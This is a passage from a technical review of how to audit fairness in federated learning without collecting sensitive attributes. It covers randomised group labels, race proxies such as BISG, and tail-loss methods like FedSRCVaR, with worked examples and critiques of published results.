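The table's figures are also conservative. They rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at least 99% of errors fall within ten standard deviations. The combined error from hundreds of thousands of independent phones closely follows a bell curve, where 99% of values lie within 2.6 standard deviations. On that basis, about 660,000 clients would be enough for an error below 0.01 at ε = 1.86. In a simulation with ten million clients, Juarez and Korolova found average errors of roughly a tenth of the guaranteed limit at most settings.

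Their privacy guarantee is weaker than they state. With their setting of ε = 1.86, a woman whose phone has a performance value of 1 reports "woman, +1" with probability 0.865 × 0.865, or about 0.75. A man makes the same report with probability 0.135 × 0.5, or about 0.067. The ratio is about 11, but ε = 1.86 allows at most 6.4. The true ε is about 2.4, and the stated value is too low because one step in the proof uses an inequality that fails for any useful setting. An easy fix is for the phones to use ε = 1.31 for the group and keep 1.86 for the performance value. The combined ε is then 1.86, and the audit needs only about a fifth more clients for the same accuracy.

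### Small groups and hospitals

Juarez and Korolova find that the error grows rapidly for groups that make up less than 1% of clients, because phones from other groups flip into the small group. Suppose 10,000 of a million phones belong to a minority. At the 1.86 setting, about 8,650 minority phones report their true group, but about 133,000 majority phones flip and report the minority group too. Majority phones therefore send 94% of the reports under the minority's label. The values from these majority phones average zero, but their random variation remains, and the server divides it by the size of a small group. The standard deviation of the minority's measured performance is about 0.06, compared with 0.002 for each group if the million phones were evenly divided.

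Stronger privacy makes this worse because more people in the majority have their group label flipped. The method therefore works much better for comparing women and men on a popular app than for auditing a small ethnic or religious group on the same app.

A federation of hospitals is too small for this method. With 100 clients in two equal groups, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.32 at the 1.86 setting, which is larger than almost any gap an auditor might look for. A hospital also treats both women and men, so it has no single group to report. It could randomise each patient's record separately, but it has no need to because it already knows its patients' sex. Adding noise to the hospital's totals instead protects patients from outsiders and makes the audit much less inaccurate.

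Randomising answers may also reduce deliberate lies about group membership. Juarez and Korolova expect this because a phone owner who fears disclosure can always claim that the software changed the answer, but they did not test it with real users.

### Does protecting the attribute hide the bias?

Juarez and Korolova conclude that protecting privacy "is not necessarily in conflict with" finding performance gaps. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. They argue in *FedPF* that strong privacy can "mask" discrimination, because randomising group labels makes the groups' rates look more alike. In their training method, clients randomise the sensitive attribute in their records and then use the altered labels to enforce a fairness limit.

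With ε = 1 and two groups, randomisation changes 27% of the labels. The 17.5-point gap in the lending example would then appear as 7.8 points, so a lender with a limit of 10 points would pass its audit.

However, this happens only if the auditor treats the altered labels as correct. The auditor knows the probability of a change, so they can calculate how much the changes shrink the gap and correct for it, as with false answers in a survey. Here, dividing the measured gap by 0.45 restores it on average, but also more than doubles the random error, so the auditor needs more people for the same precision. Juarez and Korolova's method includes such a correction, while FedPF does not.

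Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the ε below which a gap becomes undetectable, but they state it as an assumption, and it does not fit their description of the noise. For a true gap of 10 points and a limit of 5, the formula puts the cut-off at ε = 0, so the gap should always be detectable. But with groups of the same size and no correction, the noise they describe would make the gap appear smaller than 5 points whenever ε is below about 1.1.

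Their experiments do show how noisy labels can weaken a fairness method. The table gives their fairness gap on the Adult census data, with age as the sensitive attribute, for FedPF and ordinary federated averaging:

| ε | FedPF | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.711 | 0.853 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.881 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.901 |

FedPF made a large difference only at ε = 10 and above, where the attribute has practically no protection because randomisation changes fewer than one label in 10,000 if there are two groups. At the two strictest privacy settings, one comparison method had a smaller gap than FedPF, contrary to the abstract's claim that FedPF had the lowest discrimination of all the methods tested. The "up to 42.9%" reduction in the abstract comes from runs with no privacy protection. These results come from six clients and three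 runs, and most of the FedPF figures have standard deviations of around 0.2, so the exact values mean little.

FDP-Fair offers firmer evidence that privacy and fairness can coexist. Each site adds noise to its own statistics, and the method comes with a proof that the finished model's demographic parity gap exceeds the chosen limit by at most a small error. When one site holds all N records, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/(Nε). The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from the privacy noise, so the effect of the noise shrinks faster as N grows. With S equally large sites, the privacy term is √S times as large, so with ten hospitals it is about three times what it would be if noise were added once.

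In tests on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the average gap stayed below the chosen limit, but stronger privacy lowered accuracy. In a simulation with 7,200 records, accuracy also fell as the same records were split across more sites, from one to five.

The proof assumes that every site samples from the same population and that neither group is tiny. The first assumption fails when hospitals have different kinds of patients, and the second fails for many ethnic minorities. The proof also leaves out the constants, so a regulator could not use it to calculate whether a particular model might exceed a 5-point limit by 1 point or by 10.

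Juarez and Korolova are therefore right about large groups on services with millions of users, and their conclusion also holds for groups of a few thousand patients or borrowers when noise is added to the totals. For a group of 50, privacy and accuracy unavoidably conflict at any ε that gives strong protection. Each person accounts for two percentage points of the rate, so noise that hides one person has to blur the rate by at least that much.

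### Private training can harm small groups

A federation may also add noise during training so that the model reveals little about any single record. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), calculates how each record would change the model, scales down any change above a set size, and adds noise to the sum. This noise can create the gaps between groups that an audit looks for.

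Clipping, which shortens any change to the model that exceeds a maximum length, can affect groups unequally. If the maximum is 1, a typical majority record that would produce a change of length 0.8 keeps all its influence, while a minority record that would produce a change of length 4 loses three quarters of it. According to research reviewed in *SoftAdaClip* (2025), minority records often produce larger changes, so they lose more influence to clipping. Noise adds to the harm because it more easily obscures patterns that appear in only a few records.

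*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues with first showing this unequal loss of accuracy, in 2019, and cites later work that found it even with small imbalances between groups. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three causes mathematically: clipping, unequal amounts of data, and differences in how strongly the groups' features show up in the data. In the experiments in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), the privately trained model remained useful for majority groups, but its accuracy collapsed for underrepresented ones.

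The unequal harm is not inevitable. Many early studies took settings such as the learning rate from a non-private model and reused them for private training. In 2023, De Oliveira and colleagues reported that the harm did not necessarily appear when they tuned the settings specifically for private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* also reviews these results. Other researchers have changed the clipping step, and *SoftAdaClip* proposes a smoother version.

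Equal noise does not guarantee equal privacy either. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) tests how much privately trained models reveal about different groups' records and finds larger disparities than earlier tests did.

A private audit is thus least accurate for the groups that private training is most likely to harm. An auditor can partly make up for this by waiting for more applicants. If a lender has 50 applicants from a minority each year, an audit of one year's applicants at ε = 0.1 has noise of 28 percentage points in the minority's approval rate, while a single audit of ten years' applicants has noise of 2.8 points. However, the lender has to run the current model on all ten years of applications, and people whom the model treats unfairly in the first year may wait a decade for the evidence.

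## Estimating missing attributes from other data

Encryption and noise can protect a group label only if someone has recorded it. A bank that never recorded its customers' race can still estimate it from other data, such as names and addresses. Such an estimate is called a proxy, and it usually comes from a model built on people whose group is known. Proxies allow some audits that would otherwise be impossible, but their errors can make a gap between groups look much smaller or larger than it is.

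### Guessing race from surname and address

The usual proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, it multiplies two figures from the census:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. For each group, it multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's whole population that lives in the person's area. It then scales the products so that they add up to 1 across all groups.

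Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. One in 10,000 Black Americans lives in a particular area, as does one in 40,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.00006 for Black and 0.00001 for White, so someone with this surname who lives there has a 6/7, or 86%, probability of being Black.

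Location can outweigh a person's name in estimates of ethnicity. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which describes LinkedIn's system, includes an invented example in which a person called Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

BISG assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. This is not quite true, since Asian Americans with the surname Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in a Koreatown. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census, which BISG relies on, often undercounts minorities and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, so BISG's errors are strongly correlated with race.

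Few other countries publish the tables that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) presents a version that uses lists of names associated with each group instead of a full table of surnames by race, but it still needs data on where each group lives.

### Running a proxy on every client

A bank or hospital has names and addresses, so it can run BISG on its own records, but a keyboard app may have neither. The federation should have every client use the same BISG tables. Otherwise, a client could choose the version that makes its results look best.

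Each client then adds up probabilities instead of counting people. Suppose a bank has three applicants whose probabilities of being Black are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model approves the second and third. The bank counts 1.7 Black applicants, of whom 0.8 were approved. The remaining 1.3 applicants count towards the other group, with 1.2 approvals. Secure aggregation can add these figures across banks once each bank has multiplied them by, say, 10,000 and rounded them to whole numbers. The server learns two estimated approval rates, and no individual's probability leaves the bank.

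When the census tables don't cover an attribute, clients that have recorded it could train a classifier to estimate it for clients that have not. For example, US banks' mortgage records include race, so a classifier trained on them could estimate the race of credit card applicants. The estimates would be reliable only if race were related to the other data in the same way among mortgage applicants and credit card applicants.

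### How mistakes shrink a gap

When a proxy puts each person in a single group, wrong guesses shrink a gap by the same formula as false answers in a survey, because each predicted group mixes people from both true groups. Let r₁ and r₀ be the true approval rates, P₁ the share of people placed in group 1 who really belong to it, and P₀ the same for group 0. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decision once the true group is known, the approval rates of the predicted groups are

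- predicted group 1: P₁ · r₁ + (1 − P₁) · r₀
- predicted group 0: P₀ · r₀ + (1 − P₀) · r₁

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (P₁ + P₀ − 1) × true gap

With P₁ = P₀ = 0.8 and true approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted groups have approval rates of 0.56 and 0.44. The measured gap is therefore 0.12 instead of 0.20, and dividing it by P₁ + P₀ − 1 = 0.6 gives the true gap.

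P₁ and P₀, the shares of people placed in each group who belong there, depend on the sizes of the groups and the quality of the proxy. A classifier that recognises 80% of each group has P₁ = P₀ = 0.8 only when the groups are equally large. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, P₁ is 0.97 but P₀ is 0.31, because most people placed in the small group belong to the large one. The factor P₁ + P₀ − 1 then falls to 0.28, and a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.056. A correction calculated at one bank can therefore be badly wrong at another with different group sizes.

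### When mistakes depend on the decision

The correction fails when the proxy's mistakes are related to the model's decisions. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two groups of 100 people, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. In the example, 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group live in a high-income neighbourhood, and the rest live in a low-income one. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other.

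The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 0.40. A proxy that assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure a gap of 1.00. Since 70% of each predicted group actually belongs to it, the formula gives a factor of 0.4. Dividing by that factor gives a "corrected" gap of 2.5, which is impossible because no gap can exceed 1. The formula assumes that members of a group are approved at the same rate whether or not the proxy classifies them correctly, but here the lender approved every disadvantaged person whom the proxy misclassified and rejected every other disadvantaged person.

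Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly, as in the calculation with the three applicants. They call this the weighted estimator. The table compares it with single guesses for three lending policies in the same two neighbourhoods. The first two policies are theirs, and the third swaps the groups' approval rates in the second:

| Lending policy | True gap | Single guesses | Weighted |
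|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Disadvantaged group 10 points ahead of its neighbours | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Advantaged group 10 points ahead of its neighbours | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The weighted estimator is biased only when people with the same proxy values but different races get different decisions. When the proxy is neighbourhood, everyone in a neighbourhood has the same race probabilities, so the estimator cannot detect racial differences in decisions between neighbours. It understates the gap if the advantaged group does better within most neighbourhoods, and overstates it if the disadvantaged group does. It is therefore weakest at finding the most direct kind of discrimination, where a lender treats neighbours of different races differently.

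Chen and colleagues used census tract alone to estimate applicants' race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. Single guesses overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the probability required for a single guess from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%, and the overestimate tended to grow.

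The weighted estimator can be more reliable for auditing a model than for auditing human decisions. If a model's decision depends only on its inputs, and the proxy uses all of them, people with the same proxy values always get the same decision. The estimator then measures the demographic parity gap correctly, provided the probabilities are correct. Census tables cannot provide these probabilities, because they do not cover inputs such as an applicant's existing debts. Banks that have recorded race could estimate them for the rest of the federation. Even correct probabilities would not be enough to measure equal opportunity, because the model's inputs do not determine who repays.

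### Comparing surnames within a neighbourhood

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) corrects the weighted estimator by changing its assumption. Its method, BIRDiE, allows race to affect the outcome within a neighbourhood, and instead assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race, neighbourhood and any other recorded characteristics are known.

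Suppose that, in one neighbourhood, 80% of people with surname A and 20% of people with surname B are Black, and the rest are White. The model approves 44% of people with surname A and 56% of people with surname B. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and White residents, then 0.8b + 0.2w = 0.44 and 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.56. Solving these gives b = 0.40 and w = 0.60, a gap of 20 points. With equal numbers of people under each surname, the weighted estimator would give a gap of about 7 points.

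McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which includes voters' self-reported race. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The standard weighted estimate was 24.1 points, and the estimate from their preferred version of BIRDiE was 48.5.

The new assumption fails if a lender discriminates by name, or if a racial category is too broad. For example, the census tables count both Indian and Vietnamese Americans as Asian, though the two groups have different surnames and average incomes. A federation would also have to share more data, because the method needs approval counts broken down by surname and area. Many of those counts would cover only one or two people, so noise strong enough to protect their privacy would be much larger than the counts.

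### The range of gaps the data allow

An auditor who does not want to rely on either assumption can calculate every gap that is consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues prove that proxies generally cannot determine a gap unless they perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes, and they give formulas for the largest and smallest possible gaps.

In the second lending policy in the table, the high-income neighbourhood has 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged residents and 73 approvals, of which between 43 and 70 must have gone to advantaged residents. The low-income neighbourhood has 30 advantaged residents and 27 approvals, of which anywhere from 0 to 27 could have gone to advantaged residents. Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 advantaged people, and the other approvals went to the disadvantaged group. The gap in approval rates could therefore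 be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.94, and the true value is 0.10.

Under the first policy, where the lender approves one neighbourhood and rejects the other, the same calculation gives exactly 0.40 because neighbourhood predicts the decision perfectly.

A federation could calculate this range from encrypted totals of applicants and approvals for each neighbourhood. The racial shares would come from the census, but a bank's applicants may have a different racial mix from the neighbourhood's residents.

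Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Using income as well as county barely helped. Surnames would probably have narrowed the ranges, but the public data do not include them.

Better proxies can give a clear answer. Kallus and colleagues also examined a model that recommends warfarin doses, using patients' genetic variants to estimate race. These variants are closely related to both race and the right dose. The whole range was below zero for Asian patients, so the model was less likely to recognise when they needed a high dose. An auditor could report this without knowing any patient's race, but would be using genetic data, which may be more sensitive than race itself.

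### Counting groups without labelling people

An audit needs only group totals, so another option is to estimate them directly, which is called quantification. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) apply it to fairness audits in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, the model approved 580 people, including 190 women. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of women as women, and also 20% of men. Among those approved, it would label 0.8 × 190 + 0.2 × 390 = 230 people as women. An auditor who knows the 230 and the two percentages can work backwards:

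(230 − 0.2 × 580) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 190

The same calculation for the 420 rejected people gives 210 women. The approval rates are then 47.5% for women and 65% for men, which match the true rates even though many individual labels were wrong. Each client would need to report only how many approved and rejected people it had, and how many of each the classifier labelled as women.

Unlike the correction based on P₁ and P₀, this calculation can handle mistakes related to the decision, if the auditor measures the classifier's percentages separately for approved and rejected people. This requires running the lending model on an additional dataset that includes the sensitive attribute. The calculation also stays valid when the proportion of women changes, as long as the classifier recognises them equally well. It fails in the neighbourhood example because the proxy places every approved person in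 the advantaged group. Both percentages are then the same, and the formula divides by zero.

Fabris and colleagues compared six quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, such as small samples and populations that had changed since training. Quantification methods measured demographic parity better than either assigning each person a single guess or using the weighted estimator. Two of them estimated the gap precisely but were poor at inferring individuals' attributes. This makes the auditor's tool less useful for labelling people, but anyone with the same data could still train a better classifier to label them.

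### What RESFL's substitute groups represent

All of these methods estimate a particular attribute, such as race. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish them from approaches that look for other groupings in the data. Another grouping can suit the problem better; for example, dialect may matter more than race for software that detects abusive language. But if the groups are only weakly related to race, an audit based on them can overstate or understate racial bias.

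Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025), in *RESFL*, use both kinds of group in federated training. In the standard version, each client calculates how uncertain the model is, on average, about each demographic group. It reports the difference between the most and least uncertain groups, divided by the average, and the server gives less weight to clients with a large figure. Three variants replace the demographic groups:

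- Clusters of records that look similar in the model's internal features.
- Slices of the data, from the records the model is most certain about to those it is least certain about.
- Weak operational proxies, such as the recording device, the time of day or the lighting.

Wasif and colleagues write that these variants keep over 90% of the fairness and privacy gains of the version with labels. Their results support this for privacy, where the variants kept 93% to 98% of the improvement over federated averaging, but not for fairness. The table gives the fairness scores on the Adult census data and on TweetEval, a set of social media posts. Lower is fairer:

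| Method | Adult | Share of gain kept | TweetEval | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.3185 | – | 0.0439 | – |
| RESFL with labels | 0.2317 | 100% | 0.0334 | 100% |
| Clusters | 0.2485 | 81% | 0.0369 | 67% |
| Uncertainty slices | 0.2510 | 78% | 0.0375 | 61% |
| Operational proxies | 0.2475 | 82% | 0.0368 | 68% |

The TweetEval percentages are very uncertain because the differences between versions are about as large as the variation between runs. Even so, keeping around 80% of the gain on Adult without labels is useful.

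The substitute groups are harder to match to demographic groups. Clusters in census data might separate people by occupation or marital status, and so partly by sex, but nothing in the method ensures this. The slices have even less connection to demographics. Slicing groups records by uncertainty and then measures how much uncertainty differs between the groups, so it will always find a difference, whether or not the model treats women and men alike.

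The test also provides little evidence about why the variants worked. Its four clients had nearly identical mixes of people, so their reported figures should have been similar and the server would have had little basis for favouring any of them. Another part of RESFL, which removes sensitive information from the model's features, is trained on the attribute itself, so it would also need a substitute for the attribute.

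Wasif and colleagues needed the real attributes to calculate the fairness scores. A company without them could train with clusters but could not tell whether it had kept 80% of the fairness gain or none of it.

### Estimates in use at LinkedIn, Meta and Airbnb

Race estimates are already used outside federated learning. A US regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, as Kallus and colleagues recount. The case was controversial, partly because other studies had found that BISG overstated racial gaps.

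LinkedIn uses BISG because so few of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity. Badrinarayanan and colleagues considered adjusting the survey answers statistically to represent all members, but did not expect the results to be reliable enough. They also rejected inferring race from the groups that members belong to, because they did not want to assign anyone a race. Their system works as follows:

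1. A testing team calculates race probabilities for each member from surname and ZIP code, or uses a randomised version of the member's survey answer. It reduces very high probabilities, so that nobody is certain to belong to one group.
2. A product team holds the data on how its AI system performed for each member, and encrypts them.
3. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, then encrypts the other team's encrypted IDs. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so the testing team can match the records without reading the IDs.
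4. The testing team multiplies the encrypted performance figures by the probabilities and adds them up. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The system can match two tables of 20 million members in under an hour. A federation would not need to match tables, because each bank already holds both the names and the decisions. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the encryption guards against misuse by staff, whereas clients in a federation want protection from other organisations.

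In a demonstration without the encryption, Badrinarayanan and colleagues estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier analysis based only on survey answers gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps are similar, at 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, but the survey percentages are much higher, probably because senior members were more likely to answer the survey. Neither set of estimates firmly confirms the other. LinkedIn uses the weighted estimator, which would understate the gap if White members are more senior than Black members with the same surname and ZIP code. Its randomised answers and reduced probabilities would also tend to make the groups look more alike, and the team left correcting for the randomised answers to future work.

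Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe two other company systems. Meta estimates race with BISG to measure and reduce differences in who sees an advertisement, and outside organisations help it process encrypted survey answers. Airbnb compares how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races, which an outside partner estimates. Perceived race suits this purpose because a host who discriminates acts on a guest's name and photo, not on the race the guest would report.

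### Is guessing someone's race an intrusion?

Most LinkedIn members have not told the company their race, and estimating it overrides the decision of any who chose not to share it. Fabris and colleagues cite arguments that assigning people an identity from outside can itself be harmful, and that fixed categories erase people who do not fit them. Proxies link names, places or habits to a group, so they can also reinforce stereotypes. A company with a tool for estimating race could use it for advertising or for the lending decisions that the audit is meant to check.

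One defence of estimating race is that an audit needs only totals. LinkedIn recalculates the probabilities of each member's race for every test, never stores them on disk unencrypted, and deletes them afterwards. Using probabilities also avoids some of the errors that come from giving each person a single label. But the company still estimates each member's race, even if nobody sees the result. Whether that counts as an intrusion depends on whether the harm lies in the guess or in what someone does with it. An attacker who infers a borrower's race from a model update makes much the same guess, and the main differences are who learns the answer and why they wanted it. Legal limits on processing ethnicity may well apply to estimates too.

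LinkedIn also lets members opt out, which partly answers the objection about choice. But most members probably don't know the setting exists, and if those who opt out differ from the rest, the audit no longer represents everyone.

The stronger reply is that if a lender measures nothing, its model can turn down qualified Black applicants for years without anyone noticing, and those applicants never agreed to that either. This argument justifies an estimate only if it is accurate enough to reveal the problem. BISG may be accurate enough to detect a large gap between Black and White borrowers, but not one between Indian and Vietnamese borrowers. The lender would then be guessing the race of Indian and Vietnamese borrowers without learning whether its model treats them fairly.

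Asking people their race is better than estimating it when possible, and Fabris and colleagues also prefer self-reported labels. A federation could ask a sample of customers and use their answers to measure how often the proxy is wrong among approved and rejected applicants. It would still have to estimate race for everyone else, but it could calculate how much those estimates distort the gap, provided the people who answered resemble those who did not.

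## Limiting the loss of every large group without group labels

An auditor can compare groups by estimating race from names and addresses, but the comparison is only as accurate as the estimates. Without estimates, the auditor can look for an upper limit on the average loss of every group above a chosen size, whoever its members are, rather than measure the gap between particular groups such as women and men. Loss is how wrong the model is for one person, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible one.

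Such a limit covers women, men, people over 60, and groups that nobody has defined yet, such as keyboard users who mix two languages. It does not show which group has the highest loss, or how much the loss differs between any two groups.

### The tail loss

Let L be a person's loss, and let ρ be the smallest share of the population that a group must have for the limit to cover it. The tail loss is the average loss of the worst-served fraction ρ of people. Statisticians also call it conditional value-at-risk, and write it as

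T(ρ) = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)₊] / ρ }

Here c is a threshold, and (L − c)₊ is the amount by which a person's loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. A short proof shows that no group with a share of at least ρ can have an average loss above T(ρ):

1. For any person and any c, L ≤ c + (L − c)₊. Averaging over a group g gives E[L | g] ≤ c + E[(L − c)₊ | g].
2. Nobody's excess is negative, so the group's total excess is at most the whole population's. If the group's share is at least ρ, its average excess is therefore at most E[(L − c)₊] / ρ.
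3. So E[L | g] ≤ c + E[(L − c)₊] / ρ for every c, including the c that makes the right-hand side smallest.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0 for six people out of ten, and losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 for the other four. The average loss is 0.24. With ρ = 0.2 and a threshold of c = 0.4, two people's losses exceed the threshold, by 0.4 and 0.6. These excesses average 0.1 over all ten people, so the limit is 0.4 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.9. No other threshold gives a lower value. The limit equals the average of the two highest losses, 0.8 and 1.0. Those two people form a group of the required size, so no limit below 0.9 could hold for every group of two.

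| Smallest group covered (ρ) | Tail loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 |

### Computing it without the attribute

The formula uses only sums over people, so a federation's clients can compute it with secure aggregation. Suppose the ten people are patients at two hospitals. Hospital A's five patients have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.0, and Hospital B's have 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The server announces a list of thresholds, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. For each threshold, each hospital submits the sum of its patients' excess losses. At 0.2 the hospitals submit 1.4 and 0.2, which gives a limit of 1.0. At 0.4 they submit 1.0 and 0, which gives 0.9, the lowest limit on the list.

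A list of thresholds may skip the best value of c, but the limit is still valid because the proof holds for every c. If the thresholds are 0.01 apart, the limit is at most 0.01 higher than it would be with the best c. The sums don't depend on ρ, so one round of messages gives the limit for every group size.

The hospitals could not find their combined tail loss by averaging their separate ones. The worst-served fifth of patients has a loss of 1.0 at Hospital A and 0.4 at Hospital B. The average of 0.7 is too low because the two worst-served patients overall are both at Hospital A.

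No client has to know anyone's sex or race, and a phone with a single owner can take part like any other client. Each client needs the true outcomes to calculate losses. A keyboard app gets them as soon as its user types the next word, while a lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. Like any exact totals, the sums can still expose individuals over repeated audits unless someone adds noise to them.

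### Users who leave

The idea of training for unknown groups came from the problem of services losing the users they serve badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Some speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next version is trained on fewer of them and gets worse for those who remain.

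This can happen even when the model starts out fair. In one of their simulations, two groups began with the same number of users and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, the model adapted to that group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the other group.

A simpler case from the same paper shows why. A model outputs a single number. Half the users want it to be −1 and half want it to be 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. An output of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. Suppose a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay each round, and just enough new ones join to keep both groups the same size. If one group gains a small surplus, the number with the lowest average loss moves towards the one that group wants, more of its members stay, and the surplus grows by about 10% each round. Training on the tail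 loss avoids this because 0 remains the best output as long as each group makes up at least ρ of the users. Any other number would raise one group's loss above 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimization, which is closely related to the tail loss. It minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. Looking only at one group's records is a reweighting, so a large enough distance covers every group above the chosen size. It also covers more extreme reweightings, which makes the limit looser. With the distance they prescribe for groups of 20%, the limit for the ten people is 1.0, compared with a tail loss of 0.9. The 1.0 is the loss of the worst-served person.

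In a text autocomplete task with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, minority users were more satisfied on average with the method than with ordinary training, and the disparity increased less over time.

### Groups that a simple rule can describe

A method that focuses on the highest losses may focus on noise. The worst-served tenth of borrowers might include people who defaulted after an unpredictable accident or whose outcome the lender recorded wrongly. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore look only for groups that form regions of the data with many errors. They assume that sex or race correlates with the recorded features and outcomes, so a group the model serves badly will form such a region.

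Their method trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary gets each person's features and true outcome, and learns to produce a high score f where the learner's loss is high. Each of the n records then gets the weight

λᵢ = 1 + n · fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

and the learner trains on the weighted data. With four records and scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 4 for the first record and 1.33 for the others. The added 1 ensures that every record keeps some influence.

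A more complex adversary can pick out smaller regions but may also focus on individual outliers. A linear adversary worked best on the three datasets Lahoti and colleagues used, which were census income, law school admissions and COMPAS. They used race and sex only in the final evaluation. The method improved the model's ranking of people within the worst-served protected group on all three datasets, and its overall ranking on two.

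This is better evidence than a low tail loss alone, because the evaluation used real groups. But the method doesn't limit the loss for groups that the adversary can't describe. An auditor could use an adversary to search for a region where the model performs badly, but failing to find one wouldn't rule out a problem.

### FedSRCVaR

Training for the worst-case outcome across individuals was an idea that the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had suggested for federations. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, apply it. Their algorithm, FedSRCVaR, minimises a mixture of the tail loss and the average loss:

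(1 − a) · T(ρ) + a · E[L]

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the method reduces to ordinary federated averaging. At a = 0 the objective counts only losses in the tail, so a model can get worse for everyone else without raising the objective. If the six people with a loss of 0 each had a loss of 0.3 instead, T(0.2) would still be 0.9, though the average would rise from 0.24 to 0.42. Even a small positive a discourages such needless harm.

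The threshold c would be awkward to find if the server had to see everyone's loss. FedSRCVaR treats it as one more parameter to train:

1. The server sends the current model and the current threshold to every client.
2. Each client draws a batch of its records and adjusts the model by gradient descent. Records with a loss above the threshold count far more than the rest. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.1, they count 46 times as much.
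3. The client also adjusts the threshold. If more than a fraction ρ of its batch exceeds the threshold, it moves the threshold up, and if less does, it moves it down.
4. The clients return both, and the server averages them.

Over many rounds, the threshold settles near the loss that a fraction ρ of all the federation's records exceed. Because every client uses the same threshold, the tail can fall mostly at one hospital, as it does with the two patients at Hospital A. (The algorithm uses a smoothed version of (L − c)₊, so that a record's influence doesn't jump at the threshold.)

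The method adds only one number to each message. A client's adjusted threshold reveals a little about how well the model works on that client's data, but the server needs only the average threshold, so secure aggregation could hide the individual values.

FedSRCVaR suits hospitals better than phones because the published algorithm involves every client in every round, and a phone will probably take part only once. Federated averaging is practical because clients can take several training steps between messages, which reduces communication. FedSRCVaR loses some of this benefit, since the worst-served records did worse at small values of ρ when clients took 5 or 10 steps between messages instead of one. The convergence proof assumes a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks.

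### What its tests measured

Papadaki and colleagues tested FedSRCVaR on four datasets:

| Data | Prediction | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, intensive-care records | Whether the patient dies | 11 hospitals |
| ACS Employment, US census data | Whether the person has a job | 51, by location |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Which digit it is | 10, one for each digit |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | The person's gender | 2, divided at random |

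They compared it with baselines trained on pooled data, including the method of Hashimoto and colleagues and a similar one called blind Pareto fairness. They also compared it with two federated baselines, ordinary federated averaging and agnostic federated learning, which aims for client fairness by training for the worst-off client.

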